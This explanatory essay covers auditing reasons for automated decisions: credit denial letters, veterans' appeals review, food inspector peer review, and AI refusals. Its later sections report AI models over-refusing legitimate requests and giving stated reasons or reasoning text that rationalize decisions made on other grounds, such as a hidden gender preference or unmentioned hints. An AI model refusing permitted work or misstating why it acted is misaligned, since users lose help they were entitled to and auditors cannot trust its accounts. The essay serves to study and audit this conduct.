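In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what this right covered.

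The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The company might comply by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

American law does not require this. A lender could comply with Regulation B by sending the applicant with three problems a letter that listed only "recent applications, credit use, length of credit history". Under the approach the Court suggested, the lender could tell her that lower credit use would have reduced her risk from 23% to 12% and got her the loan. This explanation is more useful and avoids the problem of dividing the 19 points. It can still mislead if the lender mentions only the changes that suit it, and when there are many factors, hundreds of combinations may have been enough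 to reverse the decision.

The ruling also requires a company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. Someone outside the company can therefore examine the information even if the applicant never sees it.

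### What an auditor can check without the model

An auditor who has only the denial letter can check whether it gives reasons and whether they are specific. A letter fails if its only reason is that the applicant missed the qualifying score, or if it lists the factors behind the credit score but gives none of the lender's own reasons. The auditor can also spot vague reasons such as "credit record", but may need knowledge of the model to suggest better ones.

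An auditor who has the application file can also check whether the stated reasons are sound. If the letter cites a bankruptcy the applicant never had, that reason is false. If it gives "incomplete application" although the lender had enough information to decide, the lender has broken an explicit rule in the commentary. Other reasons are harder to contradict because the lender doesn't have to explain how they affected the decision. An applicant with 20 years of credit may be surprised to read "length of credit history", but the letter doesn't say that her history was too short.

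Reading many letters together can reveal faults that no single letter would. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 denial letters and a list of the model's inputs, and finds that the model gives a large weight to the average default rate at the applicant's college. If none of the letters mentions the college, the lender's menu of reasons probably lacks an entry for it. The auditor can find this by counting reasons instead of outcomes, without judging whether any applicant deserved a loan.

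Counting how often each reason appears in denial letters can suggest that the stated reasons did not decide the cases, but it cannot prove this. If 90% of the letters give "insufficient credit history", the lender's staff may be clicking the first item on the list, or the lender may specialize in young borrowers. Counting also cannot establish that a plausible and specific reason in a particular letter decided that case.

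### What requires access to the model

For a scorecard, the auditor needs the applicant's points for each factor, the averages the lender used for comparison and the pass mark. The auditor can then recalculate by hand how far each factor fell short of its average and check whether the letter lists the largest shortfalls. Any difference is an error or a sign that the lender changed its method.

For a machine-learning model, the auditor must be able to run the version that made the decision, using the data the lender had at the time. The basic check is a counterfactual test on the factor named in the letter, and the auditor should record how much the predicted risk falls as well as whether the decision changes. In the example with three problems, removing the recent applications lowers the risk from 23% to 16%, but the lender would still deny the application. An auditor who looked only at the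 decision would conclude that the reason was false, even though it accounted for seven percentage points of risk.

The auditor should also change factors that the letter leaves out. If changing one of them lowers the risk more than changing any listed factor, the lender may have omitted a principal reason. Changing some factors in pairs can reveal interactions that testing them one at a time can miss. In the same example, removing high credit use and short history together lowers the risk by 12 points, while removing each separately gives reductions that add up to 21.

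If several reasonable methods rank the same factor near the top, the auditor can be fairly confident that it belongs in the letter. If the methods disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement rather than mark the letter wrong just because the lender used a different method. Listing a factor that never changes the prediction, whatever else is in the application, is a clear error under any method.

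An auditor can apply these tests to a random sample of letters to estimate how often a lender's explanations are wrong. If 40 of 400 letters leave out a factor that clearly mattered more than the ones they list, about 10% of the lender's letters have this fault, give or take 3 percentage points. Unlike an approval ratio, this rate measures whether applicants got the right explanation, and a lender with a rate of zero could still be rejecting the wrong people.

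The audit has to happen while the records still exist. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, lenders must generally keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for business credit. The auditor also needs the version of the model used for the decision, and a lender that has replaced it several times since then may be unable to rerun the application.

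An auditor cannot rerun a decision that an employee made. The reasons in the letter must relate to what the employee actually reviewed, and notes made before the letter went out are the best evidence of that. The auditor can compare the notes with the letter and ask employees what they do when the menu of reasons lacks the one they need. Testing Earnest's models would not have revealed the practice that Massachusetts alleged, because it took place after the decision, when someone chose reasons from the menu.

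## Whether reviewing reasons improves decisions: the veterans' appeals experiment

An auditor who finds a wrong reason in a lender's denial letter can get that letter corrected, but the lender's later letters may be no better. A program at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals let researchers test whether reviewing reasons improves decisions, using hundreds of thousands of cases.

The board hears appeals from veterans whose claims the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has turned down, mostly claims for disability compensation. It had about 90 judges and decided 85,288 cases in 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an op-ed from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). A typical file has thousands of pages of exhibits, and a judge has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week.

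The board's judges are people, but their workload is closer to a moderation team's than to an ordinary court's. Unlike most automated gatekeepers, the board must explain its findings in every decision, and veterans who lose can appeal to an independent court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which checks whether the explanation is adequate.

### Random review of draft opinions

The board set up its quality review program in 1998. Full-time staff attorneys read a random 5% to 10% of draft opinions, and when they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

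Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the review worked. One of the four authors, David Ames, had run the board's review office. The board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back.

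They describe their estimates as precise, and a rough calculation shows why that is plausible. Five percent of 600,000 cases is 30,000. If veterans appealed 8% of decisions, a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases would measure the difference in appeal rates to within about 0.3 percentage points and the difference in the share of appeals sent back to within about 2 points, which is precise enough to reveal a large benefit.

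This comparison could miss some benefits. If the chance of a review made judges more careful with every draft, or if judges applied what they learned from one memo to later cases, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together. The study is therefore strong evidence that the program failed to fix the drafts reviewers read, but weaker evidence about whether it made judges more careful in general.

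Ho and his coauthors conclude from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. Each error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the board reported to Congress, so stricter review would have made the board look worse. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that the reviewers were very deferential when counting errors, and quotes Ames as saying they produced "an essentially arbitrary number". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, says the board used the program to placate Congress.

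The random comparison can't show what motivated anyone, but part of the explanation doesn't depend on motives. If a program reports 94% accuracy, its reviewers found errors in only 6% of the drafts they sampled. Even if judges corrected all of those errors, the other 94% of the sampled drafts would go out unchanged.

### How 94% accuracy and a 75% failure rate fit together

The board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018. But when veterans appealed decisions that the program had deemed error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time, according to SIEPR. The court figure comes from the study's earlier data, though the board had reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95% for over a decade.

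Both figures can be accurate partly because few veterans appeal. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 decisions and pass 940. If veterans appeal 8% of those, the court sees 75 and sends back 56. By the court's standard, 6% of the 940 would be flawed if the 865 it never saw were all sound, and 75% if they were as flawed as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably between these, because veterans who won everything they asked for had no reason to appeal, while some who lost may have given up.

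Even under the most favorable assumption, the accuracy rate falls to 88%, because subtracting the 56 failures from the 940 passes leaves 884 sound decisions in 1,000.

The other cause is the definition of an error. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the program's more recent rules. Reviewers look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the review team and its chief must agree before they can tell a judge about an error. The court applies a stricter standard of review to the board's reasons, and it can send a case back because the explanation is inadequate, even if the result may be right.

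SIEPR also reports a comparison of the program's reviewers and the court on the same decisions, so selection can't explain this part of the gap. The reviewers identified defective rationales at one-sixth of the court's rate.

### The board's defense

The board thinks the court's figures make it look worse than it is. Its vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended it at a House hearing in November 2023, and Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, disputed the board's statistics. House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the transcript, contains four figures that could each pass for a success rate:

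| Figure | What it counts | Who cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 92% | Decisions nobody appealed, out of all the board's decisions | Arnold |
| At least 95% | Decisions affirmed, out of those that a judge affirmed or reversed outright | The board's chairman |
| About 27% | Decisions affirmed, out of all appeals that a judge decided on the merits | Stolz |
| 5% | Denials found legally correct, out of all denials that veterans appealed | The subcommittee's chairman |

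The 95% figure leaves out every case that a judge sent back for a new decision. Stolz includes those cases and counts 411 decisions that judges affirmed in fiscal year 2022 and about 1,120 that they at least partly set aside.

Most appeals never reach a judge. Arnold said that 78% go back to the board instead, and compared them to legal settlements that bring lawyers $45 million to $50 million in fees each year but get few veterans more money. Stolz replied that VA's lawyers have to agree that the board erred. If those lawyers concede the weakest decisions, the decisions that reach a judge should be stronger than average, but judges affirmed only about a quarter of them.

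Arnold's better argument was that these cases most often need only a fuller explanation. Stolz said that the errors include ignoring favorable evidence and that the court has to disregard harmless mistakes. Neither said how many veterans win after the board decides again. Without that number, the court's high rate is good evidence that the board explains its decisions badly, but much weaker evidence that it reaches the wrong results.

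Ho and his coauthors tested whether review made decisions more likely to survive in court, where inadequate reasons are the most common problem. So a memo that helped a veteran get the right payment might not have shown up in their results if the veteran would not have appealed even without the memo.

### What the GAO found

The GAO examined the program's operation in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The board's sampling was respectable. In 2022, for example, reviewers checked 1,779 randomly chosen drafts under the newer of the board's two appeals systems and found errors in 144, an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

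The record-keeping was much worse. One official calculated the rates, with no written procedures and nobody to check the work. The board lost the original error data for two of the four years. It tried to rebuild the data from old memos and emails, but the results didn't match the rates it had reported.

The board also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers found. Judges could ignore a memo, so Curda estimated that up to 2,220 of the 23,529 decisions under the newer system in 2022 might have reached veterans with errors. This gap also matters for the experiment, because a review can fail when reviewers miss errors or when judges don't act on the memos, and these failures need different remedies.

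Curda also reported that the most common error the program found in the newer system was sending a case back to VA's benefits office unnecessarily, which made up 31% of errors. By contrast, about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. Judges who stopped sending cases back unnecessarily would therefore have done little to address the court's main complaint.

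The GAO made four recommendations, and the board agreed with three at least in principle. They were to:

- write down how it calculates the accuracy rate, and involve more than one person
- track what judges do with the feedback
- study the causes of common errors and of cases the court sends back

The board rejected the fourth, a study of how consistently its judges decide cases, because it thought this would threaten their independence. The GAO answered that it wanted to find misunderstandings of the law, not force judges to agree. The Social Security Administration already does something similar with "heat maps" that show whether many judges make a particular error or one judge keeps repeating it.

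The board has since made some changes, according to the web page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). In January 2024 it involved more than one official in calculating the accuracy rate and had its budget office review the result. By June 2024 it required judges to reply in writing to each error memo, saying whether they agreed and whether they were fixing the error. It also consulted the Social Security Administration about heat maps. The page lists all four recommendations as open. The changes make the accuracy rate easier to verify, but none of the listed changes broadens the definition of an error.

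### Food inspectors who checked each other

A different kind of review did change decisions in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Food inspectors there work alone and apply a long, complicated health code. Two of them once watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation.

In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) reports a randomized trial with the county's health department. Half the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, while the other half worked as before. The paired inspectors took turns conducting the inspection, scored violations separately, and then discussed where they differed. In weekly meetings, they worked through the items that caused the most confusion, and the department used the results to write guidance.

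The paired inspectors disagreed in 60% of their joint kitchen inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that they often agreed about the danger but cited different parts of the code. Elias managed the county's food program.

Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations. It also appeared to make them more consistent, because the increase came from those who had been reluctant to cite violations. Inspectors still differed substantially, but the county made peer review permanent.

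Some of what inspectors learned had nothing to do with the code. One veteran inspector routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, and colleagues who went along picked up the idea. The year before, a slicer that looked spotless from the outside had caused a salmonella outbreak. Someone reviewing only the written report could not have noticed that an inspector hadn't looked inside.

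The extra citations don't prove that inspections improved, because the trial had no independent record of which violations were really there. Some of the citations may have been mistaken, though the slicer example is a reason to think at least some were real. The evidence on scientific peer review has a similar gap. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds that experiments show changes in reviewers' behavior more clearly than improvements in their judgment.

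### Why one review worked and the other didn't

The two programs differed in almost every way that might matter:

| | Veterans' board | Food inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Attorney in a separate office | Colleague with the same job |
| Method | Reads the draft after someone has written it | Scores the same kitchen independently |
| What triggers feedback | An error under a lenient standard | Any difference between two scores |
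| Follow-up | A memo, which the judge may ignore | Discussion, training and new guidance |
| Published score | The board's accuracy rate | None |
| What was random | Which drafts got a review | Which inspectors took part |
| Outcome | Appeals and cases sent back | Violations cited and consistency |

The last two rows alone could explain some of the difference. Ho could detect whether inspectors applied what they had learned when they worked alone, while a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed drafts would miss similar learning among judges. Inspectors also had to change only their own citations, while the board's reviewers had to improve decisions enough to satisfy a court.

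The lenient standard is still the most convincing explanation for the board's result, because reviewers who flag few problems can't cause many corrections. An inspector who scored a kitchen without knowing the colleague's answer couldn't defer to it, whereas the board's reviewers started from a finished draft and had to find something undeniably wrong with it.

Evidence from King County also suggests that publishing a score can distort decisions. After the peer review trial, the county began posting ratings at restaurants based on their inspection results. Inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, but independent observers found no matching improvement in the kitchens. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. The incentive differs from the board's because the ratings graded restaurants, not inspectors, but in both cases people had a reason to record fewer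 problems once the count became public.

An operator that wants a review to improve its decisions should therefore keep the reviewers' findings out of its performance figures and have someone else measure accuracy on a separate sample. Neither study tested this arrangement directly. The operator could test it by randomly assigning some moderators to joint review, then comparing the decisions they make alone with those of the other moderators.

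### How far reviewers agree about reasons

If reviewers can't agree on whether an explanation is adequate, a higher pass rate may only mean that the reviewers were more lenient. The veterans' board made a similar argument when it told the GAO that the requirement to give adequate reasons is subjective, and cited research that found serious inconsistency among the court's judges.

Some disagreement among adjudicators is unavoidable. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), VA acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. GAO's later testimony, *VA Disability Benefits*, framed the problem as whether the variation stays within a range that knowledgeable professionals would call reasonable.

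The gap between the board's reviewers and the court doesn't measure this, since they applied different standards. To measure agreement, an auditor should give the same decisions and the same written standard to two reviewers, neither of whom knows the other's verdict or the result of any appeal. Suppose they judge the reasons in 200 decisions:

| | Reviewer B: adequate | Reviewer B: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
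| Reviewer A: adequate | 150 | 20 |
| Reviewer A: inadequate | 20 | 10 |

The reviewers agree on 160 decisions, or 80%. But each passes 85% of decisions, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. It is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

- Agreement expected by chance = (85% × 85%) + (15% × 15%) = 74.5%
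- Kappa = (80 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5) = 0.22

The reviewers are much less reliable than their 80% agreement rate suggests. Of the 50 decisions that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 10. If each had rejected half the decisions and they still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6. An auditor should therefore publish all four counts as well as a summary figure.

The auditor can then ask why reviewers disagreed. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes one way to do this, from a study of AI that matches patients to clinical trials. A clinician judged 32 cases without seeing the reference verdict and disagreed with it in 15. After reading the reasoning behind that verdict, the clinician could revise the original answer, stand by it, or mark both answers as defensible. The clinician stood by the original answer in only one case.

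The second round helps separate mistakes from real differences of judgment, but reviewers may defer to a persuasive explanation or a panel of experts. The auditor should therefore measure agreement from the blind round and use the second round only to explain it. Reviewers should also record which defect they found, because two people who reject the same explanation may have different objections.

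Reviewers may also agree often because their standard is narrow. The board's reviewers could probably agree quite often about undebatable errors, but they would still miss most of the defects that concern the court. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper on content moderation, warns of another possibility.

According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a platform's automated system, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misread a policy in the same way, and the check then fails without anyone noticing. To look for this, an auditor can add decisions with known defects to the sample and include at least one reviewer from outside the organization.

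## Whether an AI model's stated reasons explain its refusals

Two reviewers can agree that a reason is adequate even if it had nothing to do with the decision. In the census case, the judges had internal documents that showed how the stated reason came about. An AI model that refuses a request leaves no such documents. However, it may leave two kinds of text, and an auditor can rerun the model as often as necessary.

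### Explanations and reasoning text

Many current models write reasoning text before they answer. In it, a model may restate the request, consider whether it is dangerous and choose a response. The explanation is the part of the refusal that the model addresses to the user, such as "I can't help because the network belongs to someone else".

A model can write an explanation to fit whatever it has decided. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that models produce explanations by the same process as their answers, without access to information about how that process worked. Models also tend to agree with users, which favors explanations that users will accept. If a separate filter blocked the request, the model may not have made the decision, and any reason it gives is a guess.

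A model's reasoning text comes before its answer and can influence it, but the text may leave out what mattered most. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that when models used a hint to reach an answer, their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of cases. In the other cases, a reader would see a plausible route to the answer but not the hint the model had relied on. A refusal may also be almost certain before the model starts writing its reasoning.

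### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four openly available models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, which determines what it writes next. The researchers recorded this state at the first token of the reasoning and then let the model finish. Four safety classifiers judged the final response, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

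The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the outcome from the internal state alone. They used 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, and tested the probe only on requests not used in its training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other responses, ranged from 76% to 88% depending on the AI model, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar probe given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance.

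An early decision can be sound, because some requests are so clearly harmful or harmless that they need no deliberation. Ri and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested whether later reasoning could change the outcome.

In one test, researchers cut the reasoning off after the first 20% and had the model write eight final responses from that point. They scored each set of eight from 0, if all the responses agreed, to 1, if they split evenly. If one response differs from the other seven, the score is 0.44. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so more than half of each model's sets must have been unanimous.

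In another test, the researchers looked for swings in the reasoning, for example from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward help. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained at least one. The researchers sampled 100 final responses from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome.

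Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning largely rationalizes a decision the model has already made, but some of their results support a weaker claim. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests, although it didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. When a swing in the reasoning made a significant difference, it moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

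Reasoning text can also cause a refusal without explaining it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1 and found that the opening sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model refused. Opening sentences with almost the same meaning consistently led to different outcomes, so their meaning can't have caused the difference.

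*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also describes safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp". Kim and Kumar gave four models 1,000 harmful requests and found that the reasoning rarely explored harmful ideas. When it did, the answers tended to be more harmful. That pattern would also appear if the reasoning determined the answer, so it is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than the tests in which Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning short.

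The main tests covered only models with at most 20 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The strongest current models may reason differently, but until someone tests them, an auditor has no good basis for treating their reasoning text as an accurate record of how they reached a decision.

### Refusing while conceding the point

Sometimes a refusal contains an argument against refusing. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help getting around rules, such as one from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. An AI model wrote 1,290 requests. In about 210 of them, the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the rest, something undermined the rule:

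- the authority had no right to impose it
- the rule itself was unjust or absurd
- somebody had applied it unfairly
- the user had a good reason for an exception

Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the responses. Of 19,430 responses to requests about flawed rules, 14,650 (75.4%) were refusals. That total includes responses that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but didn't give users what they asked for.

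Grok-4 refused 42% of these requests, so an auditor who only counted refusals would have ranked it best. But it also helped with 33.5% of the control cases, compared with an average of 4.2%. It was more permissive than the other models, and not necessarily better at recognizing bad rules.

The count also leaves out what the models wrote when they refused. GPT-5.4 recorded whether each response engaged with the problem, for instance by discussing whether the censor had any legitimate authority. In 57.5% of cases it did. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

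| Share of all responses | Helped | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the problem | 14.9% | 42.6% | 57.5% |
| Did not engage | 9.7% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| Total | 24.6% | 75.4% | 100% |

Models helped in about 26% of the responses that discussed what was wrong with the rule (14.9/57.5) and 23% of those that didn't (9.7/42.5). The discussion therefore made little difference to whether the user got help. These figures pool all 18 configurations, so the link could be stronger within some models.

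If a model's response concedes that the rule is unjust, its refusal needs another justification, such as a danger to third parties. GPT-5.4 labeled about 70% of refusals as involving a separate harm of this kind, a figure Pattison and colleagues think is too high. The models still refused 59.6% of the requests that an automated check classified as requiring no dangerous knowledge.

Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's classifications. They agreed closely with it about which responses were refusals, but found that it recorded engagement too often. When it recorded no engagement, their consensus matched it 96% of the time. The 57.5% figure for engagement is therefore probably too high, while the finding that roughly a third of responses refused without engaging is more reliable.

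Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on the benchmark's standard for which rules deserve compliance. Human reviewers passed 98% of the 200 final cases they examined, but people can agree that a rule is unjust and still disagree about whether an AI model should help a stranger break it. The model has only the user's account of the situation. Some of the exceptions involve civil disobedience against rules that the benchmark treats as valid. A response that refers a tenant to a lawyer also counts as a refusal, although many people would call it good advice. An auditor who used a company's own policy as ground truth might score many of the 14,650 refusals as correct.

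### Checking a rationale against the policy

An auditor who has the written policy can avoid some of this dispute by asking only whether the system applied it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety filters that write a rationale before they allow or block a text. It checks whether the rationale applies the policy correctly (policy grounding) and whether the decision follows from the rationale (decision entailment).

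Suppose a policy forbids help with getting into other people's networks but allows users to inspect their own:

| The user asks about | Rationale | Decision | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own network | The policy allows this | Allow | None |
| Their own network | The policy allows this | Block | Over-enforcement |
| Their own network | The policy bans all questions about networks | Block | The rationale misapplies the policy |
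| A neighbor's network | The policy forbids this | Allow | Under-enforcement |

In the third row, the decision follows from the rationale, so an auditor who checked only for contradictions would miss the error.

Wang and colleagues trained a filter to reduce these faults. Its F1 score for detecting harmful requests, which combines precision and recall, was 81.6%, up from 69.9% for the original model. A rival training method produced rationales that scored higher for policy grounding and entailment (9.65 against 9.36), but its F1 score was lower (80.7%), so better rationales don't guarantee better decisions. AI models scored the rationales, and Wang and colleagues say people need to check these scores more broadly.

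Both checks test whether the rationales are sound, but a filter could pass them and still have decided on other grounds. The rationales in the training data show how easily this can happen, because another model wrote them after receiving the correct decision. Wang and colleagues also trained the filter to keep the internal components behind its rationales linked to those behind its decisions. This may have made the rationales more faithful, but scores based only on the text can't show whether it did.

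### A counterfactual test of one refusal

To test faithfulness, an auditor has to change the request and see what happens. Suppose a user asks how to see which devices are using "my neighbor's Wi-Fi", and the model refuses because the network belongs to someone else. The auditor could test this reason in five steps:

1. Save the exact request, the model version, the settings and any instructions that the company adds. Write down the feature named in the refusal, which here is that someone else owns the network.
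2. Send the original request 20 times in separate conversations, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.
3. Change only the named feature, so that the request says "my own Wi-Fi", and send it 20 times.
4. Make a control edit that changes the wording but not the named feature, such as "my landlord's Wi-Fi", and send that 20 times.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced each response mark the refusals, then compare the totals.

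The table shows three results the auditor might get:

| Refusals out of 20 | Pass | Fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my neighbor's Wi-Fi" | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| "my own Wi-Fi" | 3 | 17 | 4 |
| "my landlord's Wi-Fi" | 17 | 18 | 5 |

A pass shows that ownership affected the decision on this request, though other factors may have mattered too. The stated reason could also be faithful but unsound, for example if the policy allows the question regardless of who owns the network.

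Failing the test shows that something else in the request was enough to cause a refusal, perhaps the idea of watching other people's devices. The explanation is misleading in practice because a user who acted on it and asked about their own network would probably be refused again. But ownership may still have contributed to the original refusal. If a request contains two features that would each cause a refusal, the model will still refuse when only one is removed, just as removing the recent credit applications did not get the loan applicant approved. The auditor can check for this by removing the other suspected feature and then testing ownership again.

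In the unclear case, refusals fell even though the network still belonged to someone else, so the model may have been reacting to the word "neighbor's". Small differences in refusal rates would also be unclear, because a rate from 20 runs can be off by about 20 percentage points.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows how much the controls matter. Rastogi asked six small open models to answer questions by choosing between candidates with short profiles, and to name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence that supplied the missing fact and asked again. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. It chose that film when the added sentence mentioned the death, but not when the added sentence was irrelevant.

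The results were mixed. When one group of three models chose between four candidates, adding the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Rastogi found no significant effect when the same group chose between six candidates, or for a second group of three models. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence drew the models toward a candidate more often when Rastogi added it to the profile they had criticized than to one they hadn't mentioned. Without these controls, an auditor could have mistaken the effect of any edit to the criticized profile for evidence that the stated reason was faithful.

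Scoring errors can be just as misleading. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first program for reading the answers returned the candidate the model had rejected. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

The models in this study chose between candidates rather than refusing requests, but the same problems can affect tests of refusals. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, that an unnatural edit can itself cause a refusal, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The auditor should therefore try several natural wordings of each version and ask for explanations either every time or never.

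Some reasons are hard to test because the auditor can change only what the user claims. If a model's stated reason for refusing is that the user lacks permission, the auditor can add "I have permission" to the request, but anyone could type that. If the model still refuses, the stated reason may still be correct, because the model may have treated the claim as unproven.

### Whether explanations predict later decisions

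Tests that change only one feature can also miss how features work together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of similar cases that differed in up to two features. A model answered a question about the first case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.

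- Share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% would provide a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, the actual share ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

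But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Both choices fit a preference for saving the women, which was not part of its stated reason.

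None of these tasks involved refusing a request, and companies have since released stronger models. The results are still good evidence against treating explanations as either worthless or reliable. An auditor needs to measure how well each gatekeeper's explanations predict its decisions.

### Holding a system to its reasons

A stated reason can be useful to an auditor even if it doesn't reflect how the decision was actually made. When a court decides a case on a stated ground, lawyers can hold it to that ground in later cases, whatever the judge was privately thinking. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on commitments. People who contradict a reason they gave have to repair or withdraw it.

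A model that refuses because "the network belongs to someone else" should also refuse the same question about a school's or an employer's network, unless it can give a reason for an exception. It should not refuse on that ground when the user owns the network. An auditor could write 100 requests about other people's networks and 100 about the user's own. If the model refused 55 of the first group and 40 of the second, its stated rule would be a poor description of how it decides. The auditor would not need to know what caused the original refusal, and could repeat the test on each new version of the model.

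The main objection, from *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, is that people who explain a decision often then regulate their behavior to fit the explanation, but AI explanation systems do not. The model that refused the Wi-Fi question won't normally have a record of its reason when the next user asks. Muhammad likewise asks whether a language model that explains itself takes on any commitments.

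The objection is right about the model, but a company can make the commitment instead. It can adopt the stated reason as policy, compare later refusals with it, and retrain the model or withdraw the reason when they conflict. If the company won't do any of this, the auditor can still report the inconsistency, but nobody has promised to fix it. The auditor should also reject reasons such as "safety concerns", which are too vague for any later decision to contradict.

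Commitments are less useful to the person whose request the model refused, who needs to know what to change. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who also want explanations to be useful for audits, warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Even for an auditor, checking past refusals against the stated rule can't replace a counterfactual test, because a rule that fits hundreds of past decisions may stop fitting when the requests change, as it would have for gatekeeper C.

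## How to audit AI refusals

When a user gets a refusal, the request may never have reached the model. AI companies often run a separate filter alongside a model, and either can refuse. Before counting refusals or judging the reasons for them, an auditor has to find out which system made each decision.

### Model or filter

A model that refuses writes a reply, which may contain an explanation. A filter usually supplies much less. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter blocks a request, the response is marked "refusal" and includes a category and a short explanation. The five categories are cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and general harms. The guide's sample explanation is one sentence saying that the request could enable cyber harm. If a refusal doesn't fit a named category,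 the category and explanation are both left empty.

According to a billing guide from Anthropic, refusals by the model itself also carry this mark. An auditor who counted the marks would therefore mix the two kinds of refusal, and might not be able to tell them apart when the category is empty.

The auditor needs to separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model because they are fixed in different ways. A company can change a filter's rules, its training examples or the score at which it blocks without changing the model. To change how the model refuses, the company usually has to retrain it or rewrite its instructions.

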